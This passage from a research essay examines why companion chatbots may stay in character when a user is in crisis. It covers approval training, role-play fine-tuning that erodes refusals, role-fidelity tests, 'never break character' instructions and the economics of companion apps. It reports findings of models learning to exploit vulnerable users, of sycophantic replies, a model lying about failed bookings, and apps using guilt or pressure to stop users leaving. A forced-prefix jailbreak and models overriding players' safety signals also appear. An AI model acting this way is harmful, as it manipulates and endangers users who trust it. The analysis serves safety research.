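The conversations in these experiments were only one or two exchanges long. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what a model might learn from months of interaction with an attached user, or from being trained to retain users.

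### Why the chatbot's role matters

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (April 2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens reported a larger study built on three of the 2024 settings. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and half of the simulated users were gameable. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method Chai adopted in 2025, instead of KTO. With KTO, a single harmful reply in 160 conversations can become a training example. In this study, a harmful reply had to appear among five attempts at the same message, so a model that almost never produced one had little chance of learning to.

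For each reply, another model scored how strongly it encouraged the harmful behaviour, from 1 to 10. The researchers then calculated

Exploitation gap = (average score with gameable users) − (average score with other users)

and compared the largest gap each model reached during training. When the models played a therapy chatbot, larger ones had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap (−1 would be a perfect reverse ordering). When they played a generally helpful and friendly chatbot advising people about harmful things they had not yet tried, the correlation was +0.81. On political questions it was +0.72.

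Eshuijs and colleagues changed the friendly chatbot's instructions step by step to find out why. Calling it a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. They also had to tell the model about the user's vulnerability and remove differences in writing style, such as a validation-seeking tone, before the pattern came close to that of the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing that someone wants approval.

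The risk may therefore be greater with companion characters. A model playing a lover or a ship's navigator has no therapist's role to prompt caution, and users often reveal what they want to hear. But Eshuijs and colleagues did not test fictional roles, and their largest model was small by 2026 standards.

They also found that the protection came from safety training and not from size alone. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest safety-trained ones. Early behaviour was also a poor guide to later behaviour. Three models from the same family began with no gap, but the 4-billion-parameter one later overtook the smaller ones. A company that tested a model's crisis replies only before approval training could miss such a change.

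### What real users reward

Those ratings all came from simulated people, but Sharma and colleagues studied feedback from real users. They flagged conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In the feedback users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored such responses above alternatives. This supports the idea that people can approve of replies that are bad for them, but Claude is not a companion product, and the ratings were not of replies to users in crisis. Some users may also want to defer to an adviser.

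Meta has used approval from real users in companion training, though with more restraint than Chai's early method. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta based the main reward for its characters on trained annotators' preferences because it found user signals too noisy. It used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help choose training examples, and it removed unsafe conversations before sampling the rest. Across 15 versions, false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, and preachy replies became less common in Meta's tests. Both changes probably improve ordinary conversation. They also train the model to hold back less, which could matter in a crisis if it avoids expressing concern the way it avoids lecturing.

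Version 12 showed that this sort of training can go too far even by commercial standards. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, and emoji use had jumped. But in the live test, active users engaged 2.9% less. Meta now tries to keep that rate below 65%. This limit protects engagement, but it would not stop a harmful habit that users continued to enjoy.

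### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training going wrong involved a general-purpose assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

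OpenAI published two explanations of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

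Before the update's release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable numbers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

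OpenAI added an approval signal, saw users approve of the resulting model, and released it, then withdrew it within days. This is consistent with the simulated experiments, but it does not show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI described its conclusion as an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison of the update with and without the new signal.

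The effect of OpenAI's update on crisis replies is unknown, because neither account gives results for the questions about suicide in the company's usual safety checks. OpenAI could recognise excessive flattery as a fault because it did not want its assistant to behave that way, but the maker of a companion product, where affection and agreement are part of the appeal, might see the same change as an improvement. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help only if the company measured something other than continued use, since people may also return because they have become dependent.

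### Two routes from ordinary chat to a crisis

These findings suggest that user approval could shape crisis replies in two ways. A model might learn a general habit of agreeing in ordinary conversation and carry it into a crisis, even without training on crisis messages. Or it might learn directly from the few crisis messages in its data, because users rewarded some replies to them more than others. Both can happen at once, but they lead to different predictions.

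| Question | Habit of agreement carries over | Direct learning from crisis messages |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the company removes crisis conversations from the approval data? | Little changes | Most of the effect disappears |
| Which crisis topics does it affect? | Even those missing from the data | Mainly those in the data |
| What happens if users in crisis approve of caring breaks? | Ordinary chat may outweigh their approval | The model learns to break character |
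| Who receives the worst replies? | Anyone who seems to want agreement | Users who resemble those who rewarded harmful replies |

Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour spread easily to topics they had left out of training, and sometimes to quite different tasks. For example, a model trained to give advice on risky habits went on to lie about failed bookings. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, particularly when users disclosed vulnerability. This finding is closer to a companion chatbot's situation, because its character is usually warm.

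The 2% result is evidence for direct learning, because the model treated two groups differently according to which replies each had rewarded. A simple habit of agreement would have affected everyone. The model's scores on standard sycophancy tests also barely changed, which suggests that it had learned something narrow.

How a model learns to stay in character during a crisis affects how to prevent it. Meta's practice of removing unsafe conversations would stop a model from learning this directly from crisis conversations if its checks also caught suicidal messages, but it would not remove a general habit learned from other conversations. It would also discard ratings from users who valued a caring reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a different arrangement for the Meta AI assistant. One reward model predicts whether users will give a reply a "Love" reaction,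 and separate ones score helpfulness and safety, each on its own set of prompts. If crisis messages belong to the safety set, the Love score does not directly influence how the model learns to answer them.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether companion models learn to go along with suicidal users from crisis conversations or from a general habit of agreeing with users. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations and ratings, leaving every crisis conversation out of one copy's data, and then send both the same crisis messages. If both copies went along with suicidal users more than they did before this training, the general habit would be the likelier cause.

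Agreeing with users is also different from staying in character. A sycophantic model might drop its role as soon as a user asked it to, and might keep the role only for users who seemed to want the story to continue. The experiments on approval are therefore stronger evidence about whether a character goes along with a user's wish to die than about whether it would say it was an AI or give a crisis line number.

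### When a caring reply might win approval

Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may value a character who stops the story to ask about those thoughts, although the argument so far assumes that users in crisis reward the wrong replies. If so, learning directly from user approval would help the user, and a selection method that magnified the harmful preferences of 2% of users could magnify this preference too.

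Eshuijs and colleagues provide some indirect support. Their larger models earned high rewards in the therapy setting while encouraging little harm, so approval did not require it. Asking the user a question went with higher rewards in both advice settings. Cautious phrases, plain refusals and referrals to a professional went with lower rewards. The simulated users would probably reward Corin for asking his captain whether she is thinking of killing herself, but not for referring her to someone else. This evidence is thin, because these features explained little of the reward in the therapy setting, a second model often disagreed with the one giving the rewards, and none of the conversations was about suicide.

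Interviews suggest why a referral might disappoint even someone who wants help. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Many had turned to them because therapy was too expensive or hard to get. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate. Another wanted a person to talk to but had nobody. If a chatbot only suggested seeing a therapist, the first person still couldn't afford it. A free crisis line might be more welcome to both, if the character kept talking to them after mentioning it.

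Even a grateful user may not leave a good rating. Meta's continuation signal requires another message within ten minutes, so it penalizes a reply that leads the user to leave and call a crisis line, as Chai's continuation rule does. The Love model also labels every reply without a Love reaction as 0. A company that uses thumbs ratings can avoid this error by ignoring unrated replies, but it then learns only from users who stay to rate.

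Nor would it be enough for most users in crisis to prefer a caring break. Let p be the probability that a particular user would reward a character for going along with a wish to die. Let G be how much more reward that reply would then earn than a caring break, and L how much less it would earn from a user who preferred the break. Training on approval favours going along when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

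If G and L are equal and p is 0.2 for everyone, breaking character out of care earns clearly more approval. But if the model can recognise a smaller group for whom p is 0.7, perhaps from months of dependent messages, it would earn even more by going along with them and breaking character for everyone else. Williams and colleagues produced this pattern with 2% of users.

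## Role-play training data, character instructions and role-fidelity tests

A model can learn to stay in character even if nobody rates its replies or measures how long users keep chatting. To make a model play parts more convincingly, developers often train it further on in-character dialogue, a step called role-play fine-tuning. The model learns to continue dialogue the way the writers did, so if the training dialogue never breaks character, the model will seldom do so in similar scenes.

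### How in-character dialogue removes breaks

Each training example contains a character definition d, a chat history h, a user's message m and a target reply made up of the pieces r₁ to rₙ. Training adjusts the model to reduce

Loss = −Σ log P(rₜ | d, h, m, r₁ … rₜ₋₁), summed over every piece of the target reply

The loss falls as the target reply becomes more likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, other replies become less likely. Suppose the captain tells Corin about a bad night, and the model gives in-character replies a total probability of 0.90 and replies that break character 0.10. If training on thousands of examples raises the first figure to 0.99, the second falls to 0.01, even though no example marked breaking character as wrong.

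The effect on a crisis depends on what the data contain. If characters break their role in 2% of the target replies to a certain kind of message, a model that fits the data well will do so about 2% of the time. A dataset without crisis messages teaches nothing directly about them. The model might then keep whatever its earlier safety training taught it, or it might extend the habit of staying in role. (Some models have nothing to keep. The GPT-J model that Chai fine-tuned on novels had no safety training.)

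### What role-play datasets contain

*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes a public dataset of conversations that volunteers copied from Character.AI. Collection began in December 2022 to train Pygmalion, a family of open role-play models that Chai later tested. A script saved users' conversations and the character definitions, and contributors could keep their logs out of the public release. The dataset has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, totaling just over a million messages. Half the conversations have ten turns or fewer, and the longest has 11,491.

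Each entry includes the character's greeting, a short description and sometimes a longer definition with sample dialogue. In one entry, the model narrates a survival game in a frozen world. The user starts the story hungry and searching the snow for supplies.

Gosling and Dale scanned the logs for personal information and removed what they found. They describe no step that removed AI disclaimers or refusals, and they did not check every log, so any breaks in character probably remain in the dataset. There may be few, because the contributors were role-play enthusiasts and any reply that Character.AI had deleted would presumably be missing from the log. The paper gives no count of breaks, but anyone can search the dataset for them.

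A model trained on these logs imitates Character.AI's model. Pygmalion could therefore pick up habits that Character.AI's training rewarded, if it rewarded any, without its developers measuring retention. Pygmalion's conversations were longer in Chai's tests, which suggests that good role-play data can raise engagement even without a reward model.

When a language model writes the training dialogue, disclaimers about being an AI can disappear without anyone deleting them. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3-Max a question about forcing employees to sign illegal contracts. Without a role, it refused as "a responsible AI assistant". When its instructions described an upright, kindly character, it still refused, but it appealed to professional ethics and human dignity and did not mention being an AI. The team also scored each answer for consistency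 with the role and regenerated those that scored too low, which could remove out-of-character replies as well as poor ones.

### Safety losses across 95 characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured how role-play fine-tuning affects a model that already has safety training. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 95 characters in RoleBench, a collection of questions and answers for well-known figures. They then tested each copy on RoleBench and on AdvBench, a set of 520 requests for harmful help.

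After training, the average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the share of AdvBench requests that the models refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The trained copies complied with about 1 request in 4, up from about 1 in 65 for the original model.

The loss depended heavily on the character.

| Character | Harmful requests refused after training |
|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, a killer in horror films | 23.5% |
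| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |

Training a model on a villain's lines likely makes it refuse less often. Zhao and colleagues read the training answers and found that Gaston's riskiest ones were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. A model that learns Gaston's vocabulary also learns his contempt, and a polite refusal fits badly with both. Hawking's most typical answers were also the safer ones. Still, the copy trained to play Hawking refused less often than the original model, so a benign character did not fully prevent the decline.

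AdvBench is an imperfect guide to how a model will respond in a crisis because the right answer to every request in it is a refusal. A model could stop refusing many of these requests and still respond well to a user in despair, or keep refusing them all and turn that user away. The result applies most directly when a user asks a character for a method of suicide, which is both a harmful request and a sign of crisis. It also shows that training a model to speak like a character can weaken behaviour it learned earlier. Testing whether this includes caring responses would require crisis messages.

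The experiment was also smaller in scale than a companion product, which may run thousands of characters on one model through months of conversation. Each copy in the experiment played one character and learned from short answers.

### Keeping refusals while learning the role

Zhao and colleagues also developed a training method, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), to reduce the loss. It begins by finding the training answers most likely to weaken safety. For a question x and its answer y, it calculates

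s_role = log [P_role(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [P_unsafe(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

P_ref comes from the original model with no instructions, P_role from the same model given the character's profile, and P_unsafe from the model given the profile plus instructions to behave unsafely. SaRFT treats an answer as risky if s_unsafe is larger than s_role. Because both scores divide by P_ref, this happens when the unsafe instructions make the answer more likely than the profile alone does. For example, if one of Gaston's boasts has a probability of 0.02 with his profile and 0.03 once the unsafe instructions are added, it counts as risky.

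By this rule about 41% of Gaston's answers were risky, against about 20% of Hawking's. SaRFT does not discard them. It trains on all the answers but adds a penalty:

Loss = L_role + λ × L_KL

L_role falls as the model learns the character's lines. L_KL measures how far the model's probabilities on the risky answers have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The model can therefore learn Gaston's harmless lines without the penalty, but has to stay closer to its original behaviour on the risky ones.

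The team tested SaRFT on ten characters and three models, using AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests. The table gives average refusal rates.

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals, and its role-play scores stayed within 0.3 points of those from ordinary training. Much of the recovery came from the penalty itself. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen answers on Llama-3 still raised the refusal rate to 82.9%, though the role-play score dropped by about a point.

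Fuller protection lowered role-play scores more. ROSE, a method that steers the model as it writes a reply, brought Llama-3's refusals back to 94.5% but lowered its role-play score from 26.62 to 23.67. A company that chose between models on role-play scores would reject the safer one, even if it never considered retention.

### Training on answers that say "as an AI"

Role-play data usually lack statements in which the speaker admits to being a language model, and some evidence suggests that such statements help keep models safe after fine-tuning. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that fine-tuning on a dataset about Singapore's culture did little damage to models' safety, while fine-tuning on a medical dataset did a lot. GPT-4 had written the Singapore answers, and thousands of them contained phrases such as "as an AI", often to warn that the information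 might be out of date. The medical dataset told the model to act as a medical professional.

Li and colleagues call the first feature identity calibration. To test it, they simplified the format of the Singapore answers and used matching rules to delete the AI statements. They also made versions that told the model it was a tourist guide. They trained three models on each version, asked them 5,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

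| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| AI statements kept, no role | 3.1 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| AI statements kept, tourist-guide role | 4.5 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| AI statements deleted, no role | 39.3 | 38.0 | 5.8 |
| AI statements deleted, tourist-guide role | 64.2 | 32.8 | 6.4 |

Deleting the statements made Llama-3 much less safe, even though they were about outdated tourist information, not safety. Mistral also became less safe, and Qwen2 hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that the statements strengthen the identity a model acquires during safety training. If they are right, a model's safe behavior depends partly on its identity as an "AI assistant", and training it to take on a different identity removes some of that behavior.

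The results on role-play are less consistent. Ten comparisons for each model used datasets that differed only in whether they included a role, and covered both plain harmful questions and questions disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Adding the role made Llama-3's answers less safe in all ten. It made Mistral's safer in four and Qwen2's safer in five, though some of these differences were tiny. The roles were only occupations, without the history or personality of a companion character.

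A developer who removed "as an AI" from role-play data to protect immersion would be making the same deletion. The experiment suggests that this could weaken refusals in some models, but like AdvBench, it provides little evidence of how they would respond to a person in distress. Although Li and colleagues found that the disclaimers protected safety, they advise developers to use identity calibration sparingly, because too many disclaimers make answers wordy and spoil the user's experience.

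A general-purpose reward model might not help a developer choose safer data either. In the same study, rewriting the medical answers as lists made the models trained on them safer in most comparisons, but four of the five reward models scored most of the rewritten answers lower than the originals.

### How role-fidelity tests score a break

Role-fidelity tests give developers a number for how closely replies keep to a character. RoleBench does this by comparing a model's answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. In its common form,

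ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (words in the reply + words in the reference)

where LCS is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Nothing in the formula looks for a break. A break scores badly only if the reference answer stays in character and therefore uses different words.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) used written rules instead. Each tested model played a role while another model acted as the user, and a judge model scored every reply against each rule as 0 (kept), 1 (partly broken) or 2 (clearly broken). One role was Lord Malachar the Undying, the villain of a fantasy game. Under his stay-in-character rule, admitting that the conversation is a game or mentioning safety rules is a clear breach, and speaking "as the AI antagonist" is a partial one. Another rule requires the model to de-escalate immediately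 if the player uses a safeword, asks to stop or shows real distress.

Both methods can be applied to Corin. Suppose his captain writes that she does not want to wake up tomorrow, and the reference answer is "Rest now, captain. I will keep the watch until morning." The scores below come from the ROUGE-L formula and a reading of Malachar's two rules.

| Corin's reply | ROUGE-L | Stay in character | Respect safety signals |
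|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep now, captain. I will take the watch tonight." | 0.63 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| "Captain, are you thinking of killing yourself? I will stay with you." | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| "I am an AI, captain. Are you thinking of killing yourself? Call or text 988 now." | 0.08 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, scoring by shared wording favours the reply that misses the danger. The reply that offers a crisis line shares three words with the reference but in the opposite order, so its longest common subsequence (LCS) is one word. Corin's in-character question also scores poorly, because ROUGE-L penalises any departure from the reference. A better reference answer would change the ranking, so test writers partly decide what counts as good role-play in a crisis.

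The written rules separate the two issues, but a developer who adds the scores together can lose that distinction. The reply that ignores the captain's distress might total 2, the same as the reply that gives her a crisis line. The first reply's safety score is also uncertain, because Malachar's rule defines a clear breach as ignoring distress while continuing "intense content", and an offer to keep watch is gentle. Rules written to restrain a menacing character may not cover a tender one who goes along with a user's wish to die.

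Malachar's specification requires the model to remain threatening and lists concern for the player's wellbeing as a clear breach. If Malachar responded to real distress with sympathy, the judge could mark the same sentence as both respecting the safety signal and failing to maintain menace.

### "Never break character" instructions

Malachar's instructions resemble what a companion character's creator might write. They state that he never breaks character and end with "Stay in character at all times". The rules in between include a requirement to de-escalate.

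Ghate and colleagues ran 240 conversations of up to eight turns with each of three models. Qwen3-32B overrode the player's safety signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma4-31B in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to make the opposite error, breaking character in 73%. Its breaks were concentrated where players used out-of-game controls to interrupt the scene or step outside it. All three models had the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why a model stays in role. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on which of a model's trained habits the instructions conflict with, and that Claude's safety training made it less ready to play a villain.

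These rates do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the system looked for situations likely to cause failures and then tried variations on the ones that did. The safety signals ranged from a safeword to a request for milder content, and the paper does not give separate results for real distress. The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

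An instruction in a character definition competes with safety training because both affect the probabilities of the same reply. As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety-trained model breaks character in 90% of its replies to a certain crisis message, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the instruction "never break character" divides those odds by nine, the model breaks character half the time. If role-play fine-tuning divides them by nine again, the figure drops to 10%. The two effects may not multiply so neatly, but two moderate influences can together reverse a strong tendency before a reward model selects among the candidate replies.

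Zhao and colleagues found that instructions can have this kind of effect without further training. When they gave Llama-3 unsafe guidelines, its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 91.4% to 63.3%. Those guidelines directly encouraged unsafe behaviour. The instruction "never break character" does not, so its effect may be smaller. A researcher could measure it by sending the same crisis messages to the same character with and without that instruction, and then with an added exception for real danger. Malachar's rules contained such an exception, but two of the three models often failed to follow it.

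### Training a safety-minded role into the model

Pang and colleagues tested whether training on a good character's lines could strengthen a model's safety, given that a villain's lines may weaken it. In their method, Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning (SSRFT), Qwen3-Max invented a character who was honest, kind, polite and competent at almost any task, then answered questions as that character. The team trained other models on the answers without the character's description, so that the values would become the models' default and not depend on an instruction.

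They chose questions whose answers reveal who is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the probability that role R gave answer A to question Q is

P(R | Q, A) = P(A | Q, R) × P(R) / P(A | Q)

Suppose two roles are equally likely at first, and one gives a certain answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. After that answer, the first role is 80% likely. A question about the capital of France doesn't help distinguish the roles, since both would say Paris. The team therefore used 609 items from personality tests and a survey of social values, and rewrote them as everyday situations so that the model would not just learn to fill in questionnaires. They added 240 refusals of harmful requests, written in the character's voice.

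For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on a similar amount of ordinary conversation plus 240 standard refusals. Both versions refused most plain harmful requests, but the difference between them was clearer when the researchers forced each answer to begin with "Sure! Here is the answer you requested:". The table shows how often the models then gave unsafe answers, averaged over three sets of requests.

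| Model | No added training | Standard refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

Training on standard refusals seems to have taught the first two models mainly how to begin a refusal, so the protection weakened once the answer began another way. Something similar could happen in role-play. After a model has written that Corin puts down his lamp and takes the captain's hand, it is unlikely to continue with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Values that influence the whole reply would be more likely to last beyond an in-character opening.

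Results were mixed for the two Instruct models, which had safety training before the experiment. The safe role made one of them worse than it had been with no added training, which matters for companies that build companions on models with existing safeguards. The tests in the table used harmful requests, not messages from distressed users. A companion product would also have to add Corin's or Malachar's definition on top of the safe role, and that definition could conflict with the role's values as it does with other safety training.

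A chatbot playing a safe role may also misrepresent what it is. One training question has the speaker imagine moving to a new neighbourhood and being invited to a neighbour's home. The model answer describes the speaker as "naturally reserved" and as someone who would go with an open mind and listen more than talk. A companion trained on many such answers might treat people in crisis more kindly but also become more likely to talk as though it were a person.

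## Subscriptions, character creators and tactics that delay goodbyes

A company pays for the computing behind every reply its characters write, and how it earns that money back affects which habits it has reason to encourage. Companion products earn mostly from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six of these products. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish, a wellness product, sold premium extras.

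### What an average user earns and costs

The most detailed figures come from Character.AI's bankruptcy papers. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, concluded from them that the company had made its product worse and was still burning cash. According to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*, which reports on the same papers, revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. With about 12 million monthly users, the company took in roughly 44 cents per user and spent 58 cents per user on computing.

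The paid tier costs $9.99 a month, so $2.8 million corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of users. This is a rough estimate, because some people may pay other prices and the total may include in-app purchases. The other 97% or so brought in about 21 cents each from advertising.

These figures complicate the idea that a company profits from every extra minute of chat. If p is the chance that a user subscribes, F the monthly fee, t the hours spent chatting, and a and c the advertising revenue and computing cost per hour, then

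Monthly margin per user = p × F + (a − c) × t

In August 2026 Character.AI's advertising covered only about 36% of its computing bill, so c was well above a on average, and longer chats lost money unless they also made people more likely to subscribe. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* also attributes part of the cost to hours-long conversations, and reports that users noticed more advertisements and usage limits as the company tried to save money. Chai, under similar pressure, began requiring a subscription in some countries in January 2026. Its founder attributed the change to rising computing bills. In February new limits froze some conversations, even for subscribers.

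A company in this position has more reason to want users who keep paying than to want long sessions. Character.AI moved in that direction. 刘 (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, reports earlier figures from its former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, of more than 20 million monthly users and annualised revenue just over $30 million, or about 12 cents per user per month. Anand said the company began pushing subscriptions and advertising only in 2025. Revenue per user had more than tripled by August 2026, if both user counts measure the same thing.

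### Paid features that protect the story

Character.AI introduced its paid tier, c.ai+, in May 2023. Several of the subscriber features that the Kentucky Attorney General lists make the fiction easier to sustain.

| Paid feature | Effect on immersion |
|---|---|
| Expanded memory | The character forgets less of the story or relationship |
| "Super Swipes" | The user can probably replace unwanted replies more easily |
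| Control over tone and length | The user can steer replies towards the scene they want |
| "Turbo Mode" and no waiting room | Fewer delays interrupt the chat |
| Unlimited custom characters | The user can write as many partners and stories as they like |
| Community channels and early access to features | Little direct effect |

(The Attorney General does not explain "Super Swipes", but a swipe is a request for another reply to the same message.)

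Of the paid features, memory comes closest to selling immersion. A user who has spent months with Corin is paying for him to remember the voyage. The same feature could help in a crisis, since a character that remembers an earlier suicide attempt is more likely to recognise what a vague message means. Swipes are more worrying. If Corin stops the story to ask his captain about suicide, she can swipe to replace the question with another reply, and a company that sells easier swiping makes this easier to do. Swiping would not remove a crisis notice that the app displays outside the chat.

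These features give the company customers who have paid for an uninterrupted story and may cancel if the company keeps interrupting it. However, none of these features requires a character to stay in role during a crisis.

### How characters compete for users

Character.AI had more than 100 million characters by August 2025, according to press coverage cited by the Kentucky Attorney General. Most of them probably get very little use, while the most popular get a great deal. 刘 cites the Raiden Shogun, a video-game character whose conversations reached hundreds of millions of messages. The apps also steer people towards characters that are already popular. When De Freitas and colleagues tested characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chose from popular ones shown on the screen.

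A character's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe. The Attorney General describes a journalist's test of a character that promoted anorexia, one of many such characters with tens of thousands of user interactions. He also alleges that the company creates its own characters to match demand and market trends.

Chai offers the clearest cash reward for engagement. In 2023 it opened Chaiverse, a platform where outside developers submit language models for users to try and can win prizes based on engagement measures. People who write character definitions, by contrast, seem to compete mainly for attention, with a high chat count as the visible sign of success.

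Whether characters that break role lose users is a separate question, and chat counts can't answer it, because popular characters differ from unpopular ones in fame, subject and writing as well. A simple calculation can at least show which breaks a popularity ranking would punish. Suppose an app shows characters in proportion to the previous week's conversations, and every user who sees a break abandons that character for good. If a break occurs in a share b of conversations, then after n weeks the character has

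(1 − b)ⁿ

times as many conversations as an otherwise identical one that never breaks role.

| When the character breaks role | b | Conversations lost after 10 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a real crisis, in 1 of 300 conversations | 0.33% | 3% | 16% |
| In a tenth of dark role-play | 3.1% | 27% | 80% |
| In a tenth of all conversations | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |

The first row uses the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in conversations with Claude. The second uses the share of donated Character.AI sessions in which Zhang and colleagues found risky or dark role-play, 30.7%. The losses are upper limits under these assumptions, because not all real users would leave.

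Competition would therefore discourage false alarms far more than breaks in character when a user is in real danger. A writer who wants a popular character has good reason to stop it from announcing that it is an AI in the middle of a sword fight, but almost no reason to stop it from doing so in a real emergency. However, the easiest instruction to write is "never break character", which forbids both.

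### How companion apps answered 1,200 goodbyes

The best evidence that companion products discourage users from leaving comes from the study by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School and a research firm. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, using a list of 60 parting phrases. People said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

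The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a preset farewell, such as saying it was time to log off. Two researchers marked whether each reply tried to keep the user from leaving, and they agreed almost perfectly.

| App | Replies with a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
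| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 31.2% for all six apps and 37.4% excluding Flourish. The apps used these tactics after only four exchanges, so the tactics did not depend on a long relationship.

De Freitas and colleagues read the contrast with Flourish as a sign that a company's aims influence how its app behaves. Flourish is a public benefit corporation without premium extras, so the contrast fits, but it is one app and differs from the others in many ways. Chai is harder to fit into this explanation. It openly trained its models on whether users kept chatting, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. (The researchers reached Chai through an automated interface, which may not match what people see in the app.)

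Some of these replies may also be good role-play. A possessive lover in a romance would object to being left, and a model trained on such stories would write that objection even if no one had trained it for engagement. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning.

### What kept people chatting

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion chatbot, Jessie, on GPT-4. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with it for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Each received either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

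In a later experiment, a new group of 1,137 adults read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table covers both experiments and the audit.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the farewell | Seconds spent | Intent to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
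| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Leaving will hurt the character | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Something to miss by leaving | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, in words | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
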